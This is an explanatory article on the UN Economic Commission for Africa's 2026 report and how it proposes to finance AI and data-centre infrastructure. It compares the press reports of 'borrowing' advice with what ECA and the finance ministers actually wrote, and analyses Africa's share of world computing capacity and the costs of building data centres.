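# The UN Economic Commission for Africa's 2026 call to finance AI infrastructure with borrowing, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds

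## What is the 2026 report, and who was it written for?

On 2 April 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) released its *Economic Report on Africa 2026* at a meeting of African finance ministers in Tangier, Morocco. The report's theme is "Growth through innovation", and it covers data and "frontier technologies", ECA's term for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies such as robotics, biotechnology and renewable energy. Reuters reported the same day, in *UN tells Africa borrow, boost revenue, to fund AI push*, that ECA wanted African countries to borrow, raise more revenue at home and draw on their pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) to pay for the infrastructure that AI needs. Much of that infrastructure is data centres, buildings that house, power and cool computers that store and process data for others. Africa has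 less than 1 per cent of the world's data centres.

In the 2026 report, ECA mainly examines why two decades of African growth have done so little to raise productivity. Computing infrastructure is one of many remedies it proposes, although anyone who knows the report only from that story would take it for a plan to build data centres.

### ECA and its conference of ministers

ECA, often written UNECA, is the UN's regional economic body for Africa, based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Claver Gatete, a UN under-secretary-general, heads it as executive secretary. Its staff study economic policy, train officials and advise member governments. ECA cannot force governments to follow its advice or penalise them for ignoring it. It is not a bank, so a government that takes its advice on data centres must find the money elsewhere. Large lenders to African states, such as the World Bank and the African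 Development Bank, are separate institutions.

ECA's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026), the text before the ministers on the closing day of the Tangier meeting, does not bind ECA's members. In it, the ministers "invite", "encourage", "urge" or "call upon" them to act. According to ECA's closing release, *In Tangier, African finance ministers close 58th session* (2026), the conference also asked ECA to keep providing "demand-driven" analysis and technical support in tax policy, debt management, digital governance and several other fields.

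The meeting's full name is the Conference of African Ministers of Finance, Planning and Economic Development. It is held every year, and the 2026 conference was part of ECA's fifty-eighth session, which ran from 28 March to 3 April. A Committee of Experts met from 28 to 30 March to review the papers and agree recommendations, and the ministers met on 2 and 3 April. On the last afternoon, the ministers may adopt a policy statement with their views on the year's theme, according to ECA's agenda page, *Consideration and adoption of the ministerial statement* (2026). The theme changes each session, and ECA's conference newsletter, *Bulletin 3* (2026), lists the future of work and youth employment for 2027 and critical minerals for 2028.

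Finance ministers are an unusual audience for a report on technology, but a sensible one if the question is who pays, because they draw up budgets, sign for loans and often have a say in the rules on what pension funds may buy. ECA had sent them its case months earlier in an issues paper, also titled *Growth through innovation* (2025), which ends with questions for debate, including how to finance investment in technology. In his opening speech to the ministers, *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete at the 58th Session*, Gatete (2026) told them that the change ahead was "not simply technological; it is macroeconomic", and asked whether their budgets and debt strategies matched it.

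### Growth without productivity

ECA starts from a diagnosis. African output grew by an average of 3.5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2023, and ECA attributes almost all of that growth to more workers and more capital, meaning machines, buildings, roads and the like. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that neither more workers nor more capital explains, contributed nothing significant. Economists usually calculate it as a remainder:

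growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

In an invented economy, capital earns 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent. If capital grows by 5 per cent a year and the workforce by 2.5 per cent, they add 2 and 1.5 percentage points to output growth. If output grows by 3.5 per cent, the remainder is zero. The country is producing more by using more capital and labour, without using them any more productively. This growth is real, but each further machine per worker tends to add less than the one before, so a country that relies on accumulation alone has to invest more and more to keep growing at the same pace.

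ECA's wording of the diagnosis varies. In the executive summary of the 2026 report, ECA refers to "negative contributions from productivity". The wording is milder in the draft ministerial statement, where the contribution is "still limited" and reflects "untapped opportunities". The draft also gives a different growth figure, 4.2 per cent a year for 2000 to 2024, from UN trade statistics. In all three versions, productivity contributed little to growth.

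The cause, according to ECA, is that people and money have moved too slowly out of subsistence farming and into manufacturing and modern services, where an hour of work produces more. East Asia grew fast by making that move. ECA hopes frontier technologies will let African countries make it too, and skip some intermediate steps, since they have fewer old systems to replace. It also points to the continent's assets: about 30 per cent of the world's critical mineral reserves, 60 per cent of the world's best solar resources and a population with a median age of 19.

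The expected gains vary considerably by sector. Manufacturing benefits most consistently, through automation, industrial clusters and better logistics. Services gain quickly from digital payments and online trade. Farming gains least, because most of it depends on rain, uses few machines and has poor access to digital services. ECA acknowledges that new digital methods can also impose costs at first by disrupting old ones. This is awkward for the general argument, because agriculture employs more Africans than any other sector.

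ECA also says that technology raises productivity across an economy only where workers have the skills to use it and firms have the necessary industrial capacity, power supply and finance. On this account, a country without them could build a data centre and see little change in productivity. ECA therefore wants governments to shift their emphasis from "digital expansion" alone towards skills and productive capability.

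### Eight recommendations, one of them infrastructure

ECA makes eight recommendations to governments: strengthen the governance of frontier technologies; form partnerships; promote research, innovation and entrepreneurship; draw up inclusive policies and roadmaps; develop human capital; invest in "hard and soft infrastructure"; reform the international financing environment; and reduce the risk of investing in new technology, for example with tax incentives and loan guarantees. Reforming the international financing environment depends mostly on people outside Africa, since it concerns debt restructuring, credit ratings and global tax rules.

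The sixth includes data centres alongside high-performance computing, cloud platforms, 5G networks, science parks and charging stations for electric vehicles. ECA adds that all of these rely on dependable energy, transport and communications, which many African countries lack. The only financing idea in that passage is to build data centres and power plants together. A power plant is easier to finance if a large customer has promised to buy its electricity (an offtake agreement), and a data centre could be that customer.

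The eight recommendations also cover education. Only 13 per cent of the continent's 10-year-olds can follow a simple written story, according to ECA, and enrolment in higher education is 9 per cent, against 42 per cent worldwide. A finance minister who read all eight would find at least as strong a case for spending on teachers as on servers. Reuters focused its headline and opening on borrowing and AI, and mentioned skills training and the African free trade area lower down.

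### What a data centre is, and how a state can pay for one

An ordinary data centre might hold a bank's records, a ministry's files and the servers behind a phone app. The owner rents out space or computing time. The usual measure of a data centre's size is capacity, the electric power in megawatts (MW) that the site can supply to its computers.

An AI data centre, which the industry calls an "AI factory", is filled with specialised chips that train AI models (build them from large bodies of data) or run them (answer users' requests). These chips cost much more than ordinary servers and draw far more power in the same floor space, so the building also needs heavier cooling. According to ECA, Adil El Youssefi, chief executive of the operator Africa Data Centres, said at a round table in Tangier that a small AI factory costs $250 million to $400 million and draws 10 to 20 MW, day and night.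 El Youssefi has a commercial interest, since his company's parent, Cassava Technologies, was about to open an AI factory in South Africa, but his figures give the order of magnitude.

News coverage tends not to distinguish ordinary data centres from those with AI chips. The figure of less than 1 per cent covers data centres in general, and a country can have many of them with few or no AI chips. ECA wants more data centres in Africa because storing data abroad can cost more, slow services down and expose medical, financial or security records, and these reasons largely apply to ordinary data centres too. The risk of exposing records is part of what ECA calls data sovereignty, a country's ability to decide where its data is kept and whose law governs it. ECA does not suggest that every country should build its own data centres. Stephen Karingi, who directs its work on macroeconomic policy,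 told the ministers that data centres take a lot of resources and that "perhaps we can explore having shared data centres".

A state can pay for a data centre, alone or with its neighbours, in a few basic ways. These differ mainly in who loses money if the project fails.

A government can pay for AI infrastructure with taxes. It pays no interest on that money, but it can't then spend it on anything else. Ndaba Gaolathe, Botswana's vice-president and finance minister, said in Tangier that a 1 per cent levy on mobile phone companies had paid for most of his country's digital network in villages and schools.

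A national government can borrow by selling bonds or taking loans, at home or abroad. This is called sovereign borrowing, and it spreads the cost over many years. The government owes the interest whether or not the data centre has customers, and if the debt is in dollars, a fall in the local currency makes it more expensive to repay.

Pension funds invest contributions that belong to workers, not the government, to pay retirement incomes later. The state can allow or encourage these funds to buy bonds or shares in a data centre, but future pensioners then share the risk. A sovereign wealth fund is the state's own savings, usually from oil or mineral revenue or from budget surpluses. Using it creates no new debt but leaves the state less to draw on in a bad year, and a country that has never had a surplus is unlikely to have much of a fund.

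Blended finance combines public or donor money on easy terms with private money to make a project acceptable to investors. Suppose a data centre costs $300 million and private investors want a return of 15 per cent. If they supply all the money, the project must earn $45 million a year to satisfy them. If a donor lends $100 million at 3 per cent and investors supply the other $200 million, the project needs to earn only $33 million a year, or 11 per cent of the total. The data centre still costs $300 million to build, but investors can get their 15 per cent from lower earnings because the donor accepts a low return.

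### The price shock and falling aid

ECA published all this at a bad moment for public finance, because war in the Middle East had disrupted energy markets and shipping. Hanan Morsy, the commission's chief economist, told ministers at the conference that the conflict had raised oil prices by about 30 per cent, fertiliser prices by 35 per cent and container freight rates by almost 17 per cent. Increases like these push up the price of goods, weaken the currency and squeeze the budget in a country that imports its fuel. Other countries benefited, and Gatete mentioned an oil revenue windfall in Nigeria and unprecedented traffic at ports such as Lamu in Kenya and Durban in South Africa as ships avoided the Red Sea.

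The 2026 report relies on forecasts made in calmer economic conditions. ECA's *Overview of recent economic and social developments in Africa* (2025), dated 23 December, forecast that average inflation would ease to 9.1 per cent in 2026, partly because oil would get cheaper. The executive summary released in April still forecast easing inflation, growth of 4.0 per cent and a "favourable" fiscal outlook. On the day of its release, Gatete warned ministers that more expensive energy and tighter credit would test "already constrained fiscal space". ECA's view of what governments could afford in 2026 depended on that year's oil price, so it was already out of date on the day of publication. Its argument about productivity covers two decades and does not depend on a single year's price.

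Aid was falling too. Gatete told the conference that cuts by major donors, including the United States, had made it urgent to find other money for health care, which has relied heavily on aid. African governments fund less than 41 per cent of health spending on the continent, and households and donors cover the rest. Aboubakri Diaw, Gatete's chief of staff, said that even if every government kept its pledge to spend 15 per cent of its budget on health, the continent would still be $60 billion a year short. Diaw was launching an ECA initiative on health financing on the last day of the conference, and the appeal was addressed to the same finance ministers.

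## Did the report tell governments to borrow, and what did ministers agree?

The word "borrow" comes from Reuters. It may be a fair reading of what ECA wrote about financial markets, but it appears in none of the sentences Reuters quoted from the 2026 report, and the executive summary does not call for borrowing. The ministers in Tangier did not call for borrowing either. The statement they adopted on 3 April lists mainly tax revenue and private investment as sources of money, and does not mention government debt, pension funds or sovereign wealth funds.

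### What Reuters quoted and what it paraphrased

Reuters opened its 2 April story by saying, in its own words, that African nations "should borrow", raise more revenue and tap their pension and sovereign wealth funds. It later quoted ECA as writing that "public budgets alone will not suffice", then paraphrased ECA as saying that governments must collect more tax and tap financial markets, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and blended finance. The executive summary omits this passage, and press quotations are the only source for its wording.

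The story's opening list uses "borrow" where the later list uses "tap financial markets", and it omits blended finance. Someone at Reuters seems to have replaced a vague phrase with a plain one.

The translation is reasonable because a government cannot sell shares in itself, so a finance ministry that raises money in the financial markets nearly always does it by selling bonds. Some of the money from pension funds would probably be debt too, because a fund that buys a government bond is lending to the government.

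But there are other ways to raise money on a financial market, and they put the risk on different people. If a government sells bonds at 9 per cent to pay for a $300 million data centre, it owes $27 million a year in interest even if the building stands empty. If a company owns the data centre and sells shares instead, it owes no fixed sum, and the shareholders lose their money if customers stay away. If the company sells bonds and repays them from what customers pay, the bondholders bear the loss when those payments fall short, unless the government has guaranteed the debt. "Tap financial markets" could mean any of these, while a headline about Africa borrowing suggests government bonds.

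### How other outlets told it

Many African readers read Reuters's version of the story. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, ran the text as a list of bullet points, and iAfrica kept "should borrow" in its opening line. The headline of Ajayi (2026), *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap*, also presented borrowing as the UN's advice.

Some outlets went further than Reuters. allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing* says ECA is "calling for increased borrowing". *UN urges Africa to invest big in AI* (2026) has a milder headline but says governments should "expand borrowing". Reuters used neither "increased" nor "expand". The difference matters to a finance minister because a government can borrow for a data centre and borrow less for something else, without adding to its total debt. Advice to increase borrowing is advice to take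 on more debt overall, and nothing Reuters quoted from ECA supports that.

The news site Semafor reported the advice differently from Reuters. Its article *Africa ‘needs capital’ to reap AI boom* (2026) opens with advice to raise more capital from domestic markets. It then lists a larger share of public budgets, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and blended finance, and does not mention borrowing. This is closer in tone to what ECA published under its own name. It does not fully correct Reuters, though, because governments also borrow in domestic markets by selling bonds.

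By mid-April the strong version was the starting point for debate. In *Beyond Borrowing*, Jantio (2026) took it as given that ECA wanted governments to "expand borrowing", and called the advice timely but incomplete. Jantio worries that governments that raise money, build, and only then look for growth may end up with debts and an underused building. Jantio would have them work out who will pay for the service, and how it can grow across several markets, before they seek finance. Jantio runs an investment firm and argues that experienced investors should help design these projects from the outset, so Jantio has an interest in the advice. The point about revenue is still a good one, and it applies to pension fund money as much as to bonds.

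### What ECA published on finance

Borrowing comes up once by name in the executive summary, and there ECA wants less of it. The passage belongs to the recommendation on reforming the international financing environment, where ECA hopes that reform will mean "reducing reliance on costly external borrowing". It has three reforms in mind:

- Better procedures for sovereign debt that a country cannot repay would reduce the damage from a default.
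- Fairer credit ratings would lower the interest that African governments pay. Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, took up this point in the conference's keynote lecture. According to ECA's bulletin, Manuel accused Standard and Poor's of getting the map and the countries wrong in a recent analysis of Africa.
- Changes to global tax rules would let governments keep revenue that now leaks abroad, so they would have less need to borrow.

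ECA objects here to borrowing that is both "costly" and "external", not to borrowing in general. It presents lower reliance on foreign debt as a result of these global reforms. A cheap loan from a development bank, or a bond sold at home in local currency, would be consistent with the sentence.

ECA also proposes some forms of debt itself. In the executive summary, it suggests "innovation bonds" and regional credit lines, alongside blended finance, to move money into high-productivity sectors. Gatete (2026) explained the reasoning a week before the launch, in *Africa needs a decisive pivot towards innovation-led growth*. Banks usually lend against collateral such as land or buildings, but a young technology firm may own little besides its software. Gatete therefore wanted new financing channels for these firms, including public venture funds. The innovation bonds are meant to finance firms,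 and neither text specifies who would issue them or links them to data centres. Gatete also calls for investment in data centres but doesn't propose a way to pay for them. The only financing idea specific to data centres in the executive summary remains joint investment with power plants.

ECA also proposes loan guarantees, in which a guarantor promises to repay some or all of a loan if the borrower can't. A guarantee costs a government little at first, and in many countries it does not count as public debt when it is made, but the government has to pay if the project fails. ECA suggests guarantees mainly for start-ups and other small firms, where each loss would be small. Guaranteeing a loan for something as expensive as a data centre would be close to borrowing, because a state that guaranteed half of a $200 million loan could owe $100 million without having sold a bond.

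In its December 2025 issues paper, ECA advises governments to strengthen their national development banks, which are state-owned lenders, and to use blended finance for high-risk technology projects. It also suggests portfolio guarantees, which cover a whole group of loans instead of one. If a bank lends $10 million to a hundred small firms under a scheme that covers half its losses, and the firms fail to repay $1 million, the bank and the scheme lose $500,000 each. This makes the bank more willing to lend to firms it would otherwise turn away. ECA says it aims to attract private investment and "reduce fiscal burdens", which is hard to reconcile with a call for governments to borrow.

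The issues paper also calls for public money. ECA wants governments to classify broadband and data centres alongside water and energy in their national plans, so that they get priority for "public investment and subsidies". It also wants research spending to reach 1 per cent of GDP by 2030. ECA does not say what governments should cut to make room for this spending, or whether they should borrow the difference.

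### The statement the ministers adopted

ECA's *Report of the Conference of African Ministers of Finance* (2026) records that the conference amended the draft statement and adopted it unanimously. Thirty-nine of ECA's members sent representatives. Nine of the statement's paragraphs deal most directly with data centres and how to pay for them. In UN texts, "call upon" and "urge" are firmer than "encourage" and "invite".

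| Paragraph | Verb | What the ministers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Recognize | Africa has under 1 per cent of the world's data centres, and a larger share will take more public and private investment |
| 30 | Call upon | Governments should treat frontier technology infrastructure as a public good and a strategic asset, and work with private companies on it |
| 31 | Urge | National development plans should cover digital infrastructure as they do other core infrastructure, with "targeted public support" where appropriate |
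| 32 | Encourage | Rules should favour data centres that run on renewable energy, and governments should help them sign long-term power contracts |
| 35 | Encourage | Governments should use innovative financing and stronger national development banks to attract private investment |
| 36 | Invite | Governments should consider blended finance for risky technology projects, and guarantees for bank loans to start-ups and small firms |
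| 47 | Invite | Countries should explore and carry out joint investment plans for shared regional data centres |
| 48 | Call upon | Governments should invest more in technology by raising more money at home, including through digital tax systems |
| 57 in the draft, 58 as adopted | Request | ECA should assess how much energy data centres will need, and plan for building them together with power plants |

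Paragraph 24 is the closest to a demand for spending on data centres, but it gives no sum or deadline and doesn't divide the spending between public and private money. Its figure for Africa's share comes from a post on the blogging site Medium, according to ECA's footnote. Paragraph 48 is the firmest on where governments should find their own money, and in it the ministers start with tax. ECA's main example is Kenya, whose revenue authority introduced an online tax system in 2013 and later added AI tools that look for odd patterns in tax returns. According to ECA, combining these tools with mobile money data cut fraud in value added tax refunds by nearly 30 per cent between 2019 and 2021, though it says gaps remain for very small businesses.

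The ministers' statement does not rule out borrowing. It mentions "innovative financing" twice in these paragraphs without defining it, and a finance ministry could describe many kinds of bond as innovative. The statement neither opposes nor endorses issuing a bond to fund a data centre.

The ministers' text is also weaker than the advice ECA gave them in December. The issues paper referred to public "subsidies", while the draft statement refers to targeted support "where appropriate". ECA had wanted governments to require guarantees of renewable power in data centres' electricity contracts, but the draft only encourages them to help with signing such contracts. ECA had also written that governments should use blended finance, and the ministers invited one another to "consider" it. Such softening is normal when dozens of governments with very different budgets have to agree on one text, but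 it leaves each of them free to do very little.

### What changed on the last day

The amendments made at most small changes of wording to eight of the nine paragraphs on data centres. The other, paragraph 48, gained a new ending in which the ministers invite governments to work towards the commitments in a declaration on domestic resource mobilization, the UN's term for raising more tax and other revenue at home. A ministerial meeting organised by Morocco and ECA had adopted that declaration two days earlier, on 1 April. The new ending was the only substantive amendment on financing, and it favoured domestic revenue over debt.

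The larger change concerned sanctions. During the conference, participants had complained that individual states' sanctions on certain African countries kept those countries from getting digital tools and private capital. The final statement adds a clause on this to its preamble and a new paragraph 49, which urges the "relevant States" to lift such sanctions without conditions. It does not name the states that impose the sanctions or the countries affected. The ministers argued that sanctions also block access to international development finance, so the immediate difficulty for some of these countries may be finding anyone willing to lend.

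### A resolution on power and data centres

On 3 April, ministers also adopted a resolution on energy and digital infrastructure that is more specific about money than their statement. The conference called on international financial institutions, including multilateral development banks (lenders owned by many governments, such as the African Development Bank), to "significantly scale up financing" for projects that combine sustainable energy with data centres. It named three tools, including blended finance and partial risk guarantees. Such guarantees typically protect a private lender if a government breaks a promise to the project, for example by failing to pay for electricity it had agreed to buy.

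First-loss capital is money that absorbs losses before any other investor loses anything. If a development bank puts $60 million of it into a $300 million data centre, the bank bears the first $60 million of any losses. If the project loses $100 million, the other investors lose $40 million between them. Because they face less risk, they may accept a lower return.

Of the ministers' own texts, this resolution is the best evidence for something like Reuters's reading. Multilateral development banks provide much of their finance as loans to governments, so asking them for more would probably mean more government debt, though usually on easier terms than a bond. The ministers also encouraged countries to pay for long-term infrastructure by developing local capital markets, where governments and companies sell bonds and shares at home. Neither provision tells a government to borrow for a data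 centre, but a government that acted on either might well do so.

Participants at a round table on technology and growth also named lack of finance as a main obstacle and called for wider use of "development bonds". The session's recommendations mention blended finance and public-private partnerships, but not bonds. A second round table, on data centres and sovereignty, recommended building local data centres and supplying "artificial intelligence factories" with reliable, affordable energy. The recommendation included no financing proposal, and the ministerial statement does not mention AI factories.

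ECA's own account of the closing day weakens the claim that it advised governments to borrow more. ECA wrote that ministers had stressed the need to diversify their sources of finance "to reduce reliance on debt-financed development". A government could still borrow for a profitable data centre while relying less on debt overall, but it could not easily reduce that reliance if it followed advice to increase borrowing. In a July article on a side event at the conference, carried in allAfrica's *Financing Africa's Digital Future* (2026), ECA reported the participants' view that Africa has capital but lacks "the right kind of capital". Those participants included African multilateral lenders, which have an obvious interest in how governments choose to raise money.

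## How little of the world's computing capacity is in Africa?

Africa has about 0.6 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and perhaps 0.2 per cent of its computing power for AI. Both figures are rough, but any plausible correction would still leave them well below Africa's share of the world's people or income. The ministers in Tangier wrote instead that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the *number* of data centres in the world, which may well be wrong.

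### Where "less than 1 per cent" comes from

In its December 2025 issues paper, ECA wrote that Africa "hosts less than 1 per cent of global data centres". Its footnote cites a July 2025 Medium post, "The potential for data centers in Africa with the rise of AI", by an author called Hiedberg Insights. Anyone can publish on Medium, and ECA mentions no data behind the claim. ECA reused the footnote in the draft ministerial statement, which more definitely described the figure as a share of "the total number of data centres worldwide". The ministers kept that wording when they amended the text.

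*Empowering Africa's Future* (2026), ECA's background note for the same meeting's round table on data centres, gives a different version of the figure, in which "less than 1 per cent" is a share of capacity. Its footnote cites *Digital independence*, an opinion article on the Nigerian news site TheCable that repeats the figure several times without a source. The executive summary of the 2026 report gives no share and mentions only "limited data centres".

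The capacity version is older than the Medium post. It appears in the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (April 2025), which ECA's background note cites on another point. Someone probably restated the share of capacity as a share of buildings.

### Counting buildings

The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa* (2026), counts 211 operating data centres on the continent in 2025, with 56 more due by the end of 2026. The Africa Data Centres Association, which represents the industry, puts the number at 220 to 230, according to *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026). With 225 data centres, Africa would have less than 1 per cent of the world's total only if that total exceeded 22,500. ECA gives no world total, so the ministers' version is unsupported.

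Even a correct count of data centres would be a poor measure of computing capacity. A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW and a new AI site 100 MW or more, according to Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026), but each counts as one. The number of carrier-neutral data centres (those open to any telecoms company) in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 75 to 72 while their total capacity grew, according to *Africa's data centres and cloud infrastructure* by the South African operator Teraco.

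People who set targets also confuse the number of data centres with their capacity. El Youssefi told the Tangier round table that the number of data centres had to increase tenfold to meet demand from governments, according to ECA's conference report. DPI Africa's *Africa's data sovereignty moment*, an account of the same round table, says that capacity must grow tenfold. Wamkele Mene, who heads the secretariat of the African free trade area, said Africa would need more than 700 data centres by the end of 2035, which w.media's *Africa needs 500 data centers in nine years* (2026) treats as 500 more than today. Those 500 would add 500 MW if they averaged 1 MW each. If they averaged 20 MW, they would add 10,000 MW and cost perhaps twenty times as much.

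### Capacity in megawatts

The best recent figure for Africa's share of world data centre capacity is 0.6 per cent, from the Africa Data Centres Association in February 2026. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the association counted 360 MW of active capacity, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. The association's members gain from the impression of a shortage, so the 0.6 per cent needs checking. The same article gives world capacity as 5.5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,500 MW. That can't be right, because it would make Africa's share 6.5 per cent, and the Americas alone have 43.4 GW in operation (Data Centre Magazine, 2026).

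A forecast from the property consultancy Knight Frank allows a better check. In its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), it expects 33 GW of new capacity worldwide over two years, which it describes as growth of 24.6 per cent a year. If the world starts with C gigawatts, then:

C × (1.246² − 1) = 33, so C ≈ 60

Africa's 360 MW is 0.6 per cent of 60 GW, which matches the association's figure.

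Other estimates differ, mainly because analysts disagree on what to include. Obinna Isiadinso of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, estimated that Africa has about 500 MW of installed capacity, or 1 per cent of the world's total. *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*, the Guardian Nigeria article that reports his estimate, also gives a world total of 122 GW, which would make the share 0.4 per cent. Dividing the association's 360 MW by the same total gives 0.3 per cent. It is therefore safe to say that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's capacity, and the true figure could be well below that.

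### Data and AI chips

Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics estimates that Africa accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the world's use of public cloud services, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. These services are the computing that firms rent from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Africa's share of their use is the nearest measure of how much of the world's data is processed there, though nobody has a good one. Some of that use may run on servers abroad.

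Two other figures are easy to confuse with Africa's share of computing capacity. DPI Africa reports that Africa generates less than 1 per cent of the world's data, but this measures where data is produced, not where it is processed. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, told the Tangier round table that African data made up only about 1 per cent of the data used to train AI. That is also separate from where the computing happens, since a data centre in Virginia could train a model on Swahili text.

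Zibi estimates that Africa has roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing resources. This figure is the most relevant to ECA's call but also the least certain, because it comes from one analyst and companies seldom publish how many AI chips they have or where they are. Africa's total is so small that a few large purchases could change it noticeably.

Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people and produces about 3 per cent of the world's output. Africa's output is a little over $3.4 trillion a year, according to ECA's issues paper.

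| Measure | Africa's share of the world | Compared with its 3 per cent of output |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity (Mzekandaba, from the industry association) | 0.6 per cent | one-fifth |
| Use of public cloud services (The Guardian Nigeria, from Zibi) | 0.3 per cent | one-tenth |
| AI computing (The Guardian Nigeria, from Zibi) | 0.2 per cent | one-fifteenth |

The United States has about 120 watts of data centre capacity per person and Africa about a quarter of a watt, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. Comparing capacity with economic output is fairer, because people with little money buy few digital services. Per dollar of output, the ratio is about 13 to 1. Most of the gap per person therefore reflects Africa's low incomes, but a large gap remains after allowing for them.

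Internet use is also low. Only 28 per cent of Africans use mobile internet, and the average smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa uses 6.7 gigabytes of data a month, compared with 21.6 worldwide, according to Aimuengheuwa.

### One large market and many small ones

South Africa accounts for most of the continental figure. Introl, which sells services to data centres, estimates in *Africa's AI Data Center Boom* that the country has roughly 70 per cent of African capacity, in 56 data centres. That estimate is loose, but Baker McKenzie reports that South Africa's largest operator alone has about 190 MW, more than half of the association's total for the continent.

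If the 70 per cent figure is right, South Africa has about 250 MW for 63 million people, or 4 watts each. The other 1.4 billion or so Africans share about 110 MW, which is less than a tenth of a watt each and under 0.2 per cent of world capacity. AlgeriaTech's *A Continent Tripling* gives a higher figure for South Africa, about 350 MW out of 360 MW for all of Africa. That would leave 10 MW for the rest of the continent, where a single expansion in Nairobi is due to add up to 15 MW.

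Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt come next. Together with South Africa, they have 46 per cent of the continent's data centres, according to ECA's background note. AlgeriaTech counts more than 25 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya. Most are small. iXAfrica's Kenyan site, advertised as the first and largest of its kind in East Africa, has 4.5 MW. Introl reports that the company has announced a second site of 53 MW. Morocco's finance minister, Nadia Fettah, told the conference that her country wanted to become Africa's primary hub for AI.

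The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* counts 39 African countries with at least one data centre, which leaves about 15 with none. The industry association counts 38. Both figures overstate how widely computing has spread, because one small data centre is enough for a country to be counted.

### Is the share rising or falling?

The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 MW of power for its computers, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is more than two and a half times the active capacity of all data centres in Africa combined.

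The industry association expects African capacity to more than triple by 2030, to about 1.2 GW, if companies build everything they have announced. Wolfenden (2026), in *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment*, reports that the association also expects world capacity to quadruple over the same period and Africa's share to stay broadly flat. If world capacity quadrupled from 60 GW to 240 GW, Africa's 1.2 GW would be 0.5 per cent of the total. If it only tripled, Africa's share would rise slightly from today's level, to almost 0.7 per cent.

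The next two years look steadier. To hold its 0.6 per cent, Africa needs about 200 MW of the 33 GW that Knight Frank expects worldwide, and it has 238 MW under construction. Beyond that, forecasts for Africa vary widely:

- McKinsey consultants expect demand to rise from about 0.4 GW to between 1.5 and 2.2 GW by 2030, according to Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues (2025), in *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics*. This is a forecast of what customers will want, not of what companies will build.
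- Arizton's *Africa Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio*, a database for sale to investors, lists 61 future data centres with nearly 2.46 GW. The association's list of projects under construction or planned comes to 0.9 GW.
- Baker McKenzie writes that announced projects could take South Africa alone past 1.2 GW, as much as the association expects for the whole continent.

Announced projects may never be built, so the 238 MW under construction is the most reliable of these figures. Based on that figure, Africa's share of ordinary capacity is roughly flat and could fall by 2030. Its share of AI computing is more likely to be falling already, because most of the giant sites driving world growth are AI sites outside Africa. Zibi also sees Africa's relative position declining even as its capacity grows.

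### Does the figure support ECA's argument?

ECA is right that Africa has very little computing capacity. Few people could have objected if it had written "capacity" instead of "number" and cited the industry association. Zibi's figure of 0.2 per cent would have been more relevant to a report about AI, though ECA would have needed to say how uncertain it is.

ECA and the ministers read too much into this figure. In paragraph 24 of their statement, the ministers blame Africa's low share for higher costs, delays and risks to data. But the share also depends on how much everyone else builds. If American companies stopped building, Africa's share would rise without making any African service cheaper or faster. A bank in Lusaka needs a reliable, affordable data centre close enough to use, and Africa's share doesn't show whether it has one. New capacity in Johannesburg would raise the share without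 adding any in Chad or the Central African Republic.

Computing does seem to cost more in Africa, at least for AI. Renting one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour there in May 2026, roughly 85 per cent more than the benchmark price, according to Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks such prices. The allAfrica article that quotes Rees partly blames power shortages. Building more data centres on the same weak grids would not remove that part of the cost.

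In Africa outside South Africa, only about a third of the data centre capacity that companies have built is live or fully fitted out, compared with about 74 per cent in South Africa, Wolfenden reports. A shortage of buildings is therefore not the main problem everywhere. In the Americas, customers had already committed to 88.9 per cent of the capacity still under construction, according to Data Centre Magazine. A government that took Africa's low share of the world's computing capacity as proof of unmet demand could borrow to build more space in a market where much of the existing space is empty.

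## What does an AI data centre in Africa cost, and can it earn the money back?

A new AI data centre in Africa costs roughly $26 million to $36 million per megawatt, and more than half of that goes on chips and related equipment that may be out of date in about five years. The owner can earn the money back if customers rent most of the chips soon after the site opens. Cassava Technologies says its AI data centres filled faster than it expected, but ordinary African data centres have often taken years to fill, and chips lose value during such a wait.

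### Building, chips and electricity

A standard data centre costs about $11.3 million per MW worldwide, according to the industry report that Aimuengheuwa summarises. That pays for the building and its power and cooling equipment. Fitting it out for AI can cost another $15 million to $25 million per MW. Most of that extra money presumably goes on AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) and the servers that hold them.

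| Cost | Per MW | 10 MW site | 20 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $11.3m | $113m | $226m |
| Chips and other fittings | $15m–25m | $150m–250m | $300m–500m |
| Total | $26.3m–36.3m | $263m–363m | $526m–726m |

African sites tend to cost more than the worldwide figures, because operators import much of the equipment and need more backup power. A generator can take up to 18 months to arrive. If a developer has borrowed $100 million at 10 per cent a year, it will owe about $15 million in interest over those 18 months, before it has any customers.

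El Youssefi's figures from Tangier are lower, at $250 million to $400 million for 10 to 20 MW. If the lower figure is for 10 MW and the higher one for 20 MW, that is $20 million to $25 million per MW, close to the cost of the chips and fittings alone. Cassava installs its AI chips in data centres it already owns, so El Youssefi may have left out most of the cost of a building. A government building on an empty site with a budget of $400 million for 20 MW could end up well over $100 million short.

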